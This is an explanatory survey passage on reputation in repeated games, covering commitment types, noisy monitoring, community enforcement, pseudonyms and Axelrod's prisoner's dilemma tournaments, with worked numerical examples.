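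A weak chain can expect a total of 82. It gets 5 in each of the first fourteen towns, for a total of 70. In the fifteenth, it does as well by fighting as by accommodating, and accommodating would bring it 2 in each of the last six towns, for a total of 12. The chain would get 40 under backward induction with common knowledge and 100 with a binding commitment, so a 1 per cent doubt raises its expected total by 42, compared with 60 for commitment.

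Very little doubt is needed, because each extra town halves the chance required to keep firms out. With ten or more towns remaining, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. But the chain must also care enough about later towns. With Selten's payoffs, a weak chain whose discount factor is below 0.4 accommodates the first firm that enters.

Kreps and Wilson find that if potential entrants never take a fight as evidence of weakness, only one pattern of play is possible in equilibrium, except at borderline parameter values. Without that restriction, there are stranger equilibria in which even a tough chain accommodates at first because fighting would make it look weak.

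A reputation is much less profitable when the other side has one to protect too. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single rival that can enter repeatedly and may be the kind that always enters. The two may then fight a long price war, each losing money while it waits for the other to give in, even if each began almost certain that the other was weak.

Milgrom and Roberts reach similar conclusions without supposing that anyone enjoys fighting. In their model, fighting always costs an established firm more than sharing a market. But the entrants think the firm might be following a fixed rule, either always to fight or always to share. The cost of fighting varies between established firms, and some entrants have such poor alternatives that they would enter even if they were sure of a fight.

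Milgrom and Roberts prove that this game has only one sequential equilibrium. The established firm fights if its cost of fighting is below a threshold, which is higher when more markets remain. If the firm's discount factor is 0.9 and one entrant in five would enter regardless, the threshold approaches about 2.6 times what the firm gains from keeping a market to itself instead of sharing it, as the number of remaining markets grows. The same threshold applies to a firm that fights every entrant in an endless series of markets. The small chance of a rule-follower therefore gives a long finite game nearly the same incentives as an infinite one, at least in its early stages.

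Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping companies used against new competitors early in the twentieth century. This practice is consistent with the model, but they admit it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to deter later entrants.

### How much depends on the odd type?

All of these models still have a last round, and in the prisoner's dilemma a maximizing Bob defects in it. He may also stop imitating tit-for-tat earlier. Ann can expect this, so she can infer little from a long record of cooperation about what he will do in round 100. The proof does not guarantee any cooperation in a 50-round game with g = l = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, though cooperation may still occur.

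The odd type's strategy matters at least as much as its probability. Suppose Ann thinks Bob may be someone who cooperates whatever she does. Cooperation then fails, even though this type seems more generous than tit-for-tat. Such a Bob would never punish her, so she defects in every round, and a maximizing Bob gains nothing by imitating him. Tit-for-tat supports cooperation because it punishes defection, which gives Ann a reason to cooperate.

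Kreps and colleagues show that some natural doubts about a player's payoffs do not sustain cooperation. If Bob is known to be an ordinary maximizer with the usual payoffs, and the only doubt is whether Ann enjoys mutual cooperation, ordinary maximizers defect throughout. If each player has this doubt about the other, they can cooperate until near the end, but only if each expects the other to do so. There is also an equilibrium in which ordinary maximizers always defect.

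Fudenberg and Maskin proved that an arbitrarily small chance that a player is irrational can support any of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows in an infinitely repeated game, provided the finite game is long enough. Which payoffs result depends on the kind of irrationality the theorist assumes. The narrow predictions of the 1982 models therefore come from their choice of irrational types, and exploitation is as easy to support as fair cooperation.

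Kreps and Wilson thought that a clever choice of the initial doubt about a player's type might produce any desired result, and that "nothing in the theory of games" would help anyone make that choice. Predicting what a maximizer will do in a long finite game therefore requires knowing what the other players think it might be. Later theorems establish a minimum payoff for a patient player who meets a series of short-lived partners, and this minimum depends much less on which other types those partners consider possible.

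## How uncertainty about type can replace commitment

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proved that a patient player who meets an endless series of partners, each of whom plays only once, gets almost its Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium. The result requires only that the partners see some chance, however small, that the player is a commitment type that always takes the Stackelberg action. They may also consider any number of other types possible.

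### Counting the doubtful customers

In the product-choice game, the Stackelberg action is high effort, and a customer buys the custom product only if she thinks the chance of high effort is at least 50 per cent. Suppose customers believe there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is committed to high effort and a 99 per cent chance that it is a maximizer. Each customer sees the firm's effort in all earlier sales. Wolitzky sets out the general form of the proof, which considers what a maximizer would earn by choosing high effort every time.

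1. Let μ be a customer's belief that the firm is committed, and h the probability she gives to high effort in her own sale. A committed firm is certain to make high effort, so by Bayes' rule the next customer's belief, after seeing high effort, is **μ/h**.
2. If the customer bought the standard product, h was at most one half. The belief that the firm is committed therefore at least doubles.
3. In every other sale h is at most 1, so the belief never falls.
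4. Six doublings take it from 1 per cent to 64 per cent. From then on customers think high effort at least 64 per cent likely and buy the custom product. At most six customers can therefore buy the standard one.
5. The firm earns 0 from those six sales and 2 from all the others. The worst case is that the six come first, and then it averages 2 × 0.99⁶, or about **1.88**, at δ = 0.99.
6. In equilibrium the firm has no better plan than the one it follows. Since constant high effort would bring it at least 1.88, its equilibrium payoff can't be lower.

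Without the 1 per cent doubt, a patient firm could end up with any average from 1 to 2. The doubt raises the minimum to 1.88. The table gives the guarantee for other values. Where the count gives less than 1, the table shows 1, because the firm can always get that much from low effort.

| Initial chance that the firm is committed | Most standard purchases | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
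| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 1 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

In the folk theorems, patience makes the loss of future business a stronger deterrent. In reputation models, as Samuelson (2012) points out in the lecture slides *Reputations*, it makes building the reputation a smaller sacrifice, because a fixed number of bad rounds matters less to a player who cares more about the future. The number of bad rounds rises only slowly as the initial chance of commitment falls, so making the committed type ten thousand times rarer adds thirteen rounds.

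The proof establishes a lower bound on the firm's payoff without working out what anyone does in equilibrium. Constant high effort is bound to teach customers to expect high effort, which is all that a customer who buys only once needs to know. They need not become convinced that the firm is committed. If, for instance, the maximizer made high effort in every sale from the start and customers expected it to, they would learn nothing about its type from its record, and their belief that it is committed would stay at 1 per cent forever.

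### Imitating a type that randomizes

Levine and Fudenberg extended the theorem in 1992 to partners who see only noisy signals of what the player did, and to commitment types that randomize. Mailath and Samuelson prove both extensions using Olivier Gossner's method, which is based on relative entropy, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. If the firm imitates a commitment type, the customers' expected prediction errors, added up over all sales, can't exceed −log μ, where μ is now the initial chance of that type. If that chance is 1 per cent, the limit is about 4.6. Each customer who wrongly expects low effort from a firm that always exerts high effort adds at least log 2, about 0.69, to the total, so there can be at most six such customers, as before.

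Customers might also think there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm makes high effort at random in two-thirds of its sales. Once customers are convinced, a maximizer who imitates this type sells the custom product and averages 2⅓. But high effort two-thirds of the time is hard to tell from a coin toss, so a wrong guess now uses up as little as 0.057 of the total, and up to about 81 customers may buy the standard product first. With that delay, imitation guarantees nothing useful at δ = 0.99, but about 2.17 at δ = 0.999.

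That is more than 2, the most the firm could get in any equilibrium when customers were sure it was a maximizer. So customers' doubt about the firm's type can recover some of the value of commitments that rewards and punishments alone could not replace.

Noise slows learning in the same way. Suppose customers see only a signal of past effort that is right two-thirds of the time. Mailath and Samuelson report that if customers have no doubt about the firm's type, the repeated game has only one equilibrium outcome, in which the firm always exerts low effort and earns 1. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is the type that always exerts high effort, it earns at least 1.84 at δ = 0.999, although the noise eventually wears its reputation away.

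### Someone has to be the real thing

The maximizer in this theorem is not bound by any commitment, but it profits because customers think some firms may be. Samuelson notes that, for any commitment type customers consider possible, a sufficiently patient firm can do as well as if they were certain it was that type. But if customers are sure that the firm is a maximizer, the probability they initially assign to a commitment type is zero, and doubling leaves it at zero. The firm is then in the ordinary repeated game, which has no such guarantee.

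Critics object that the result requires customers to consider exactly the right type possible. Samuelson answers that people may well consider many types possible, so the firm can imitate the one it likes best. If the best type is missing, the firm imitates the next best and has a lower guaranteed minimum payoff. This answer is reasonable for firms, since most people have met someone who does careful work out of stubbornness, but it is weaker where everyone knows how the agent makes its decisions.

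Uncertainty about a player's payoffs isn't enough to replace commitment. Mailath and Samuelson point out that a commitment type can also be a player with unusual payoffs, but those payoffs must make the committed action best for it in the whole repeated game. A firm that prefers high effort in any single sale could still change its behaviour if later customers rewarded it for doing so. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) studies firms that can erase parts of their record at a cost. If customers know that the firm is opportunistic and are unsure only about its payoffs and its cost of erasing, no reputation forms in any equilibrium. If an honest type is also possible, customers' trust grows with the length of the firm's good record. Sales on eBay show a similar pattern.

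For promises, the natural type to imitate is one that keeps its word. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) let a patient player announce an action before taking it. The honest type chooses its announcements to suit itself but always does what it announced. This type is hard to imitate because the announcement is itself evidence about the player's type. For example, if opportunistic firms promise high effort more often than honest firms do, the promise makes customers more suspicious. The patient player still gets at least its expected Stackelberg payoff in every equilibrium if its partners are slightly unsure which actions are open to it at the time. Without that uncertainty, it may get much less.

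### News about what the firm really is

Imitation also works less well if customers can learn the firm's type in another way. Suppose that after each sale they receive an independent report on whether the firm is committed. Over time these reports will almost certainly expose a maximizer. Mailath and Samuelson, following work by Thomas Wiseman and Ju Hu, show that the floor can survive even for a very patient firm, which cares mostly about the distant future. Whenever the reports have persuaded customers to expect low effort, one sale with high effort surprises them and raises their belief that the firm is committed.

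The floor on the firm's payoff falls as the reports become more accurate. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, the formula gives a very patient firm a guaranteed payoff of about 1.77. At 70 per cent the guarantee is about 1.02, and with better reports it is no higher than the 1 the firm could get anyway. The firm may still earn more if customers punish low effort in the ordinary way, but its imitation no longer ensures that it will.

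In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Dilmé and Kolb (2026) analyze the chain store's problem when a public signal about whether the chain is tough arrives after every period. A small chance of toughness still keeps all the early entrants out if the series of towns is long enough, but only if the cost of fighting is below a certain threshold. The threshold stays finite however patient the chain is, even though the value of keeping rivals out forever grows without limit as its patience rises. An ordinary chain may find fighting too costly if later signals will soon reverse what entrants learn from the fight.

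Partners must also see the behaviour that is meant to convince them. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs changing when the players don't move at the same time. Suppose a customer decides whether to buy, and the firm then chooses its effort. If she doesn't buy, nobody learns what the firm would have done. Even with a positive chance that the firm is committed, there is an equilibrium in which the maximizer earns nothing. The chain store doesn't have this problem, because it wants entrants to stay out.

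The original proof also assumes that buyers never forget anything. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) finds a class of games in which a patient seller secures high returns from reputation no matter how few past periods each buyer remembers. However, *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) finds that if buyers see only a few of the seller's past actions and learn mainly from what earlier buyers chose, they may learn so slowly that a patient seller gains nothing from its reputation.

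### When the partner looks ahead too

Unlike a customer who buys once, a long-lived partner cares how the firm will react to her choice, and this can remove the floor. Mailath and Samuelson give an example, adapted from Klaus Schmidt, in which Bob's type is uncertain and Ann is his only partner. The payoffs below, with Bob's listed first, use one value from the range their example allows.

| | Ann: left | Ann: centre | Ann: right |
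|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob: top** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| **Bob: bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

If Bob could bind himself to top, Ann would choose left and both would get 10. Ann assigns probability 0.8 to Bob being a maximizer, 0.1 to his being committed to top, and 0.1 to his being an enforcer. An enforcer plays top as long as Ann alternates between left and right, and switches to bottom forever if she departs from that pattern.

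In one equilibrium, Ann alternates and all three types of Bob play top. She averages about 9.5. If she chose left every time, she would get 10 from the maximizer and the committed type but at most 1 from the enforcer, for an average of at most 9.1. So she keeps alternating, and Bob averages 1.5. If he played bottom, he would reveal himself as a maximizer, and after that both would get 1 a round. He can play top for a thousand rounds without improving his position, because Ann never doubted that he would. She worries about how he would respond if she changed her own behaviour, and she can't learn that from his record of playing top.

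Schmidt found an exception. If the commitment action holds the partner to her minmax payoff, she has no worse punishment to fear, so once she expects the action she may as well play her best reply to it. A player who is much more patient than she is then gets nearly his Stackelberg payoff again. Schmidt calls these "games of conflicting interests." The chain-store game is one, because a rival can do no better than stay out when the chain always fights. The prisoner's dilemma is another, but its Stackelberg action is defection, and a reputation for defecting guarantees only the 0 that a player could get anyway.

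The product-choice game isn't one of them. High effort gives the customer 3, while she can guarantee herself only 1, so she has something to lose. Without further assumptions, a reputation for harshness is safer with a patient partner than a reputation for good service. This counts against the hope that reputation will make maximizers trustworthy.

Economists have found several ways to recover part of the floor. Martin Cripps, Schmidt and Jonathan Thomas showed that a partner can't go on accepting less than her minmax payoff from an action she has come to expect, which gives the patient player a weaker guarantee. In one standard coordination game, this guarantee is 2.25, compared with a Stackelberg payoff of 3. Ann will also respond properly if one of Bob's possible types punishes her for failing to. Noise can also help, because if Bob sees Ann's choices imperfectly, he will sometimes punish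 her by mistake, and over time she learns what would provoke him.

These results all assume that one player is far more patient than the other. When both are equally patient, the floor can disappear even if they want the same thing. Wolitzky describes a game analysed by Cripps and Thomas in which each player gets 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to B. If that chance is small enough and both are patient enough, there are equilibria in which both average almost nothing, even though either could keep choosing B to try to convince the other. Greater patience makes Bob willing to spend more rounds convincing Ann, but it also gives her more to lose by responding too soon, so she needs more convincing.

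### One reputation in two disputes

Bargaining is the best-developed case in which each side is uncertain about the other's type. In a model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, two parties each hold out for the larger share of a prize, and either may be a type that never concedes. The party less likely to be that type concedes at the start with some probability. If Ann's chance of being stubborn is 10 per cent and Bob's is 4 per cent, and they are otherwise alike, Bob concedes immediately with probability 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. Ann therefore benefits from the chance that she is stubborn, even if she isn't. If Bob doesn't concede immediately, the probability that he is stubborn rises by Bayes' rule to 0.04/0.4, or 10 per cent, the same as Ann's, and each then waits on equal terms for the other to concede.

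In *Reputational Spillovers*, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) add a third party. A central player, such as a government with two groups of creditors, bargains with two opponents at once, and everybody sees every concession. If she gives in to one opponent, the other learns that she isn't stubborn. She never does better in this setting than in two separate negotiations. She does equally well if she is at least as likely to be stubborn as either opponent, and strictly worse if her reputation for stubbornness lies between theirs.

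A player in two disputes at once is hurt by the presence of her stronger opponent, who can wait at the start while she and the weaker one try to outlast each other. Conceding to the weaker opponent would lose her both disputes, so she is more reluctant to do it than if she faced him alone. In equilibrium, the weaker opponent gives in less often at the start, and she may have to give in herself. The weaker opponent gains most when her other dispute is the larger one. Her loss remains even as each player's probability of being stubborn shrinks towards zero, provided that the ratios between these probabilities stay the same.

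In Pei (2025), *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, there are no hidden types, and players can commit openly. Two players divide a good in every period, and each can give up a small amount of payoff to bind himself to a demand of at least half. Incompatible demands destroy that period's good. If neither player commits, they repeat the last division they reached. When today's division has no effect on later ones, any player who commits demands the whole good. When it does affect later ones, and the players are patient and lose little by committing, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period. So even players who can bind themselves may moderate their demands only when today's division affects later ones.

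### A reputation that drives customers away

So far a reputation has at worst been useless or reduced a player's share of a bargain. In a model by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, the wish to look honest destroys trade altogether. Mailath and Samuelson present a simple version, which fits a car mechanic well. Each motorist needs either a major or a minor repair, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair gives each of them a payoff of 1, and the wrong one gives each −2. Their interests coincide, so in a single encounter the motorist hires the mechanic and he does the right repair.

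Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that he is a bad mechanic who always does the major repair. Later motorists see which repairs he did but not which ones the cars needed. One minor repair would prove he isn't a bad mechanic, since a bad mechanic never does any. Until he does one, each major repair makes motorists more suspicious, even if the car needed it.

1. If a good mechanic always does the right repair, each major repair doubles the odds that he is bad. Motorists stop hiring him once they think that more than two-thirds likely, which takes eight major repairs in a row.
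2. Suppose he has done seven, and the next car needs a major repair too. Doing it earns him 1 and ends his career. Doing the minor repair costs him 2 but clears his name, and at δ = 0.95 his future business is worth 19. He does the minor repair.
3. The motorist can work this out. A mechanic who will do the minor repair whatever the car needs is worth (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 to her, so she doesn't hire him.
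4. Seven major repairs are therefore already enough to end his career. The same reasoning now applies after six, and so on back to the first customer.

If the mechanic is patient enough, nobody ever hires him, however small the chance that he is bad. This version of the result assumes that motorists hire a mechanic they know to be good. The argument works like backward induction, though the game has no last round.

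The firm in the product-choice game looks good by doing what its customers want, but the mechanic can look good only by doing what a bad mechanic wouldn't, which is sometimes the wrong repair. If he could bind himself to make whatever repair each car needed, he would have plenty of work. Unlike Gauthier's farmer, he would be easier to trust if he were about to retire, because he would have no later customers to impress.

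## Unobserved actions and anonymous partners

The motorists saw which repairs the mechanic did, but not which ones the cars needed. Many partners have to judge each other on similarly incomplete evidence. A delivery may be late because the supplier was careless or because a road flooded. Customers who punish every late delivery will sometimes punish a supplier who did his best, but if they excuse every one, he has no reason to take care.

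### Punishing bad luck

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and neither can see what the other does. After each round, both see a public signal that is either good or bad. It is bad with probability 0.05 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one defects. They cooperate until the first bad signal and then defect forever.

1. Let W be the total value of cooperation to each player. It survives each round with probability 0.95, so W = 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × W, which gives W ≈ 6.9. That is an average of **0.69** a round.
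2. Defecting gains 0.5 now and raises the chance of losing all later cooperation by 0.45. Since **0.5 ≤ 0.9 × 0.45 × 6.9 ≈ 2.8**, both players cooperate.
3. If defection raised the probability of a bad signal only to 0.1, the expected loss would be much smaller. Since **0.5 > 0.9 × 0.05 × 6.9 ≈ 0.31**, cooperation would fail.

Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so when the bad signal comes, both players know that it was bad luck. They have to stop cooperating anyway, because defection would go unpunished if they forgave bad signals. Players who could bind themselves to cooperate would ignore the signal and earn an average payoff of 1.

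A milder punishment wastes less.

| After a bad signal | Average if both cooperate until then | Does it deter defection? |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect forever | 0.69 | Yes |
| Both defect for two rounds | 0.92 | Yes |
| Both defect for one round | 0.96 | No |
| A public draw ends cooperation with a chance of about 13% | 0.94 | Just |

Let e be the probability of a bad signal when both cooperate and d the probability when one defects. If bad signals hurt both players equally, the best average they can reach this way is **1 − ge/(d − e)**, which is 0.944 here. The formula doesn't contain δ. More patient players can make punishments rarer, but each punishment then hurts them more, and the two effects cancel out. With the weaker signal, where d is 0.1, the players need a δ of at least 0.952 to cooperate at all, and even then they average only 0.5.

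Edward Green and Robert Porter based a theory of cartels on this problem in 1984. Their firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which falls when a rival overproduces but also when demand is weak. If the price drops below a set level, they all produce more for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again. Every price war in equilibrium follows a fall in demand, and the firms know this. Rotemberg and Saloner's firms, which can see demand before they choose, instead cut prices in booms.

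Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that very patient players can avoid nearly all of this loss if the public signals are informative enough. The signals must help the players identify who defected as well as whether anyone did. If Ann and Bob each have their own signal and Ann's is bad, they can shift a little future payoff from her to him instead of both defecting. This deters Ann, and Bob receives most of what she loses. With enough patience, the players can come close to any feasible average payoffs above their minmax payoffs. If there is only one signal and it responds in the same way to either player's defection, the players can't tell whose payoff to reduce.

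This folk theorem doesn't cover a firm whose customers each buy only once, since a customer who has left can't receive a later reward. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) gives the highest payoff such a firm can reach in the product-choice game when customers know it is a maximizer. The loss has the same form as before, with g = 1. If bad signals follow high effort 5 per cent of the time and low effort 50 per cent of the time, even a very patient firm averages at most 2 − 0.05/0.45, or about 1.89.

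### When each player sees something different

Private signals cause a further problem, because the players no longer have a shared record they can use to decide when to start punishing. Suppose Ann and Bob each get a private signal about the other's last action, with the same error rates as before, and both plan to play grim trigger. After the first round, Ann sees a bad signal. She knows Bob planned to cooperate, so she concludes the signal was wrong. He has probably seen a good signal about her and will go on cooperating. Punishing him would risk ending a valuable relationship over an error, so she ignores the signal. But if she ignores bad signals, Bob can defect without being punished.

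Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, who also devised the mechanic example, found equilibria in which neither player has to guess what the other saw. Suppose g = l = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Each player cooperates in the first round and after every good signal, but only 18 per cent of the time after a bad one. If Ann defects, she gains 0.5 whatever Bob is doing, but she makes him about 37 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the next round. His cooperation is worth 1.5 to her, so her expected loss after discounting is also 0.5. Both players are therefore willing to follow the strategy after any signal.

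They average 0.94, as much as in the best symmetric arrangement with a public signal. But each is indifferent between punishing and forgiving the other, so a slight preference for forgiving would undo the arrangement. Takuo Sugaya later proved a folk theorem for private signals under fairly general conditions, using much more complicated strategies.

### Reputations that wear away

Customers' doubt about a firm's type can make up for poor signals, but only for a time. When signals of effort were right two-thirds of the time, a 1 per cent chance of commitment guaranteed the firm at least 1.84 per sale at δ = 0.999. But Cripps and colleagues prove that if the firm is a maximizer, the probability customers assign to its being committed eventually falls to zero in every Nash equilibrium.

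For the theorem to hold, every signal must be possible after every action, and a long enough record must reveal which action a firm has been taking. Customers must also have a single best reply to the committed type's behaviour, and that behaviour must not be an equilibrium of the single-round game. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose customers never settle on the truth. After an endless record they still can't tell the two types apart, so they must expect a maximizer to make high effort too.
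2. They therefore buy the custom product whatever the latest signal was.
3. The firm eventually realizes this. Low effort now gains it 1 and costs it nothing for a long time, so it makes low effort.
4. Customers can predict this, which contradicts their expectation of high effort.

If customers can see effort directly, a reputation can last forever, because a single lapse proves that the firm is a maximizer. If they see only noisy signals of effort, one lapse has less and less effect as their opinions settle. The firm can then lapse occasionally with little immediate harm to its reputation, but over time these lapses reveal that it is a maximizer.

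This is compatible with the guarantee of 1.84, which is an average calculated at the first sale. At δ = 0.999, sales after the 5,000th make up less than 1 per cent of that average. Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria of this example in which a patient firm averages more than 1.75 but almost certainly ends up making low effort in every sale.

The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens, and it may take a very long time. Under the formula that gave 1.84, the guarantee stays above 1 until customers put the chance of commitment at about one in two trillion. The firm may have little reason to care about a loss that far off. But Cripps and colleagues point out that later customers do, and that an observer may not know how old a relationship is.

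A follow-up paper, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004), extends the result to a long-lived partner whose opinion of the player is private. A maximizer can permanently keep a reputation only for behaviour that could be part of an equilibrium if everyone knew its type. Imitating a committed type can therefore replace commitment for a while, but a firm bound to high effort would never lose its reputation for it.

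### What keeps a reputation alive?

Customers learn the truth because they have an unlimited record of a firm that never changes. Mailath and Samuelson survey models that relax one of these assumptions.

In Phelan's model, the firm can change hands without customers noticing. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of this after each sale, one new owner in five is committed to high effort, and customers can see past effort. After a low-effort sale, customers know that the owner was a maximizer, and they put the chance that a committed owner has just replaced him at 1 per cent. Each high-effort sale then roughly doubles their estimate of the chance that the owner is committed. Five in a row raise it to 51 per cent, at which point a maximizer chooses low effort and his reputation falls back to 1 per cent. He may also choose low effort earlier, because he picks between high and low effort at random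 while he rebuilds his reputation.

Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson show that occasional changes of owner can support a lasting guarantee even with noisy signals. Suppose signals are right two-thirds of the time, δ is 0.999, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a new owner after each sale. If 1 per cent of owners are committed, then by their formula a maximizer earns at least 1.56 per sale from any point onwards, however bad its record. Customers can never rule out that a committed owner has just arrived, so a maximizer can always persuade them again with a good run.

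Reputation can motivate effort even when the other possible owners are bad. In one of Mailath and Samuelson's models, some owners are inept and can only make low effort. A competent owner works hard to show that he isn't inept, and he has to keep showing it because the firm may have changed hands since the last sale.

Short records can also sustain a reputation. In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, customers see only the last few rounds. The firm cheats as soon as its visible record is clean, then rebuilds it. If the record is long enough and the firm patient enough, the firm earns close to its Stackelberg payoff from any point onwards. Ekmekci finds a similar payoff when a ratings agency sees every signal but publishes only its current rating, chosen from a small set. Customers who see a high rating buy the custom product, and the firm exerts high effort because a low rating would bring a period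 of punishment. Customers would eventually learn from a complete archive that the firm was a maximizer, but they can't learn enough from a single rating.

### Cooperation among strangers

In all these models, customers can connect past behaviour to a particular firm. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe a harder setting, in which people meet in random pairs, see only their own dealings and don't know whom they have met. A victim can't identify who cheated him, so he can't punish the cheater or warn anyone.

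Kandori, in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), and Ellison, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), showed that cooperation is possible even among anonymous partners. Everyone cooperates until a partner defects, and then defects against every later partner. Those partners do the same, so defection spreads through the population and eventually reaches the person who started it.

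Suppose g = 0.5 and 1,000 people meet in pairs each round. The number of defectors roughly doubles every round, so the first defector has about ten rounds before most of his partners defect. Expecting this deters him from defecting if δ is at least about 0.89, compared with 0.33 for a fixed pair. For a million people, the threshold is only about 0.95, because defection needs just ten more doublings to spread through the population.

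Contagion also requires victims of defection to be willing to defect in turn. A victim may prefer to keep cooperating, because this slows the spread and leaves more cooperators for him to meet. In a group of four with g = l = 0.1, the threat of contagion outweighs the gain from defecting if δ is at least 0.21. But greater patience makes the threat less credible here, because if δ is above 0.41, a first-round victim does better by cooperating once more than by defecting immediately.

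Ellison's solution is to soften the punishment. Before each round, a public random draw decides whether the contagion continues or everyone starts afresh. According to *Lecture 16* (2023), a set of slides from Northwestern University, lowering the chance that the contagion continues makes victims more willing to defect, since they gain less by slowing it down, but it also makes the original defection more tempting. If players are patient enough, some probability makes victims willing to defect while still deterring the original defection, whatever g, l and the size of the group.

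*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* also reports that these equilibria survive small amounts of noise and remain nearly efficient. But Ellison warned that contagion would fail to sustain cooperation if one player were "crazy" and always defected, since that player would set off a new wave of defection after every restart.

### A few bad apples

*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that the problem extends beyond contagion. Suppose that in an anonymous population of 10,000, each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of being a bad type who always defects. About 100 people will be bad types, but nobody knows the exact number.

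1. If Ann, a maximizer, defects in every round, the population behaves exactly as if it contained one more bad type.
2. One extra bad type is hard to notice, because no particular number of them has a probability above about 4 per cent. Her defection therefore has little effect on how others behave.
3. Ann must do at least as well in equilibrium as she would by always defecting. It follows that bad types can't earn more than maximizers by more than about 4 per cent of the range of possible payoffs.
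4. But someone who defects always does better than someone who cooperates with him. If maximizers cooperated often, the gap would be larger than this.

As the population grows, maximizers almost always defect, however patient they are. This result depends on uncertainty about the number of bad types. If everyone knew that there were exactly 100, a 101st defector would stand out.

Doubt about types helped the firm in the product-choice game because customers could see its individual record and respond to it. In a large anonymous group, imitating a type has almost no effect on how others behave, so the type most worth imitating is the one that defects.

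### What public records add

Kandori also considered communities in which everyone has a visible label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if it updates these labels systematically. The list of the guilty in the Covenant Game serves as such a label, and with it even a large community needs no more patience than a fixed pair. A person who always defects soon gets a bad label, and others can defect against him without punishing anyone else.

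A label is more useful if it shows whether a defection was an offence or a punishment. Daniel Clark, Drew Fudenberg and Alexander Wolitzky found that records based only on a person's own actions support less cooperation than records that also take the partner's action into account. Word of mouth could supply the missing information, but people need a reason to report truthfully, and a victim may stay silent if reporting a breach would end his own dealings with the cheat.

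Knowing who did what doesn't always solve the problem of bad types. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, study large populations that can reward and punish particular people. Cooperation still fails if the bad types' action secures them more than the population's average payoff. Voluntary contributions to a public good are an example, because the community can reward people for contributing but can't stop those who never contribute from enjoying the good. In the labelled prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a known defector gets 0 while most people get close to 1, so the result doesn't apply.

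Labels can also be wrong. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* notes that Kandori's model and many later ones leave out noise. It proposes a model in which the best achievable welfare depends on the amount of noise, and finds that community enforcement suits low-stakes relationships, such as exchanging advice or recommending people for jobs.

### Dropping a bad name

A record deters cheating only if the cheater can't discard it. On a website where anyone can open a new account with another email address, he can cheat, abandon his name and return as a newcomer. This lets him escape blame nearly as well as the Invisible Foole does with a magic ring. If others trust newcomers immediately, he can earn 1+g in every round.

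Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). One remedy is to impose dues on newcomers, either a fee or worse treatment at first. If the dues are worth F, a cheat gains g now and loses F in the next round, so honesty is at least as good if **F ≥ g/δ**. With g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the dues must be at least 0.56. Refusing to deal with newcomers for one round would lower their payoff by 1, which is more than enough.

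Honest newcomers have to pay the dues too, since nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Dues of 0.56 would take about 6 per cent of the 10 that an honest newcomer could expect from the community. New firms in Shapiro's model face the same kind of cost when they sell good products at the price of bad ones.

When names are easy to replace, people also learn little from a bad record, because its owner will abandon it. A long good record is still worth protecting, since its owner would have to start again without it. But if accounts are free to open, he can also open several and use them to praise one another.

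Friedman and Resnick propose instead giving each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace and that others can't trace to their real name. People could then stay anonymous but couldn't escape a bad record. Someone would still have to check that nobody received two pseudonyms.

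## Computer tournaments and simulations

An equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies, but people entering a community seldom know what those strategies are. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tried to find out which strategies do well against a mix of others. He invited people to submit computer programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then ran the programs against each other.

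### Axelrod's tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod 1980) describes the first tournament. Axelrod recruited 14 entries, mainly from experts in game theory, and added a program that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against each of the others and 200 against a copy of itself. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so g = 1 and l = 1/2. Two programs scored 600 each if they cooperated in every round and 200 each if they defected in every round. The program with the most points over all its matches won.

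Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points. It can't outscore any single opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won by scoring nearly 600 points with each of nine other programs, while its rivals kept falling into mutual retaliation. Most of its lead came from games with two programs from the middle of the table. Tit-for-tat scored 597 with each, while the runner-up scored only 310 with one of them and the third-placed program only 158 with the other.

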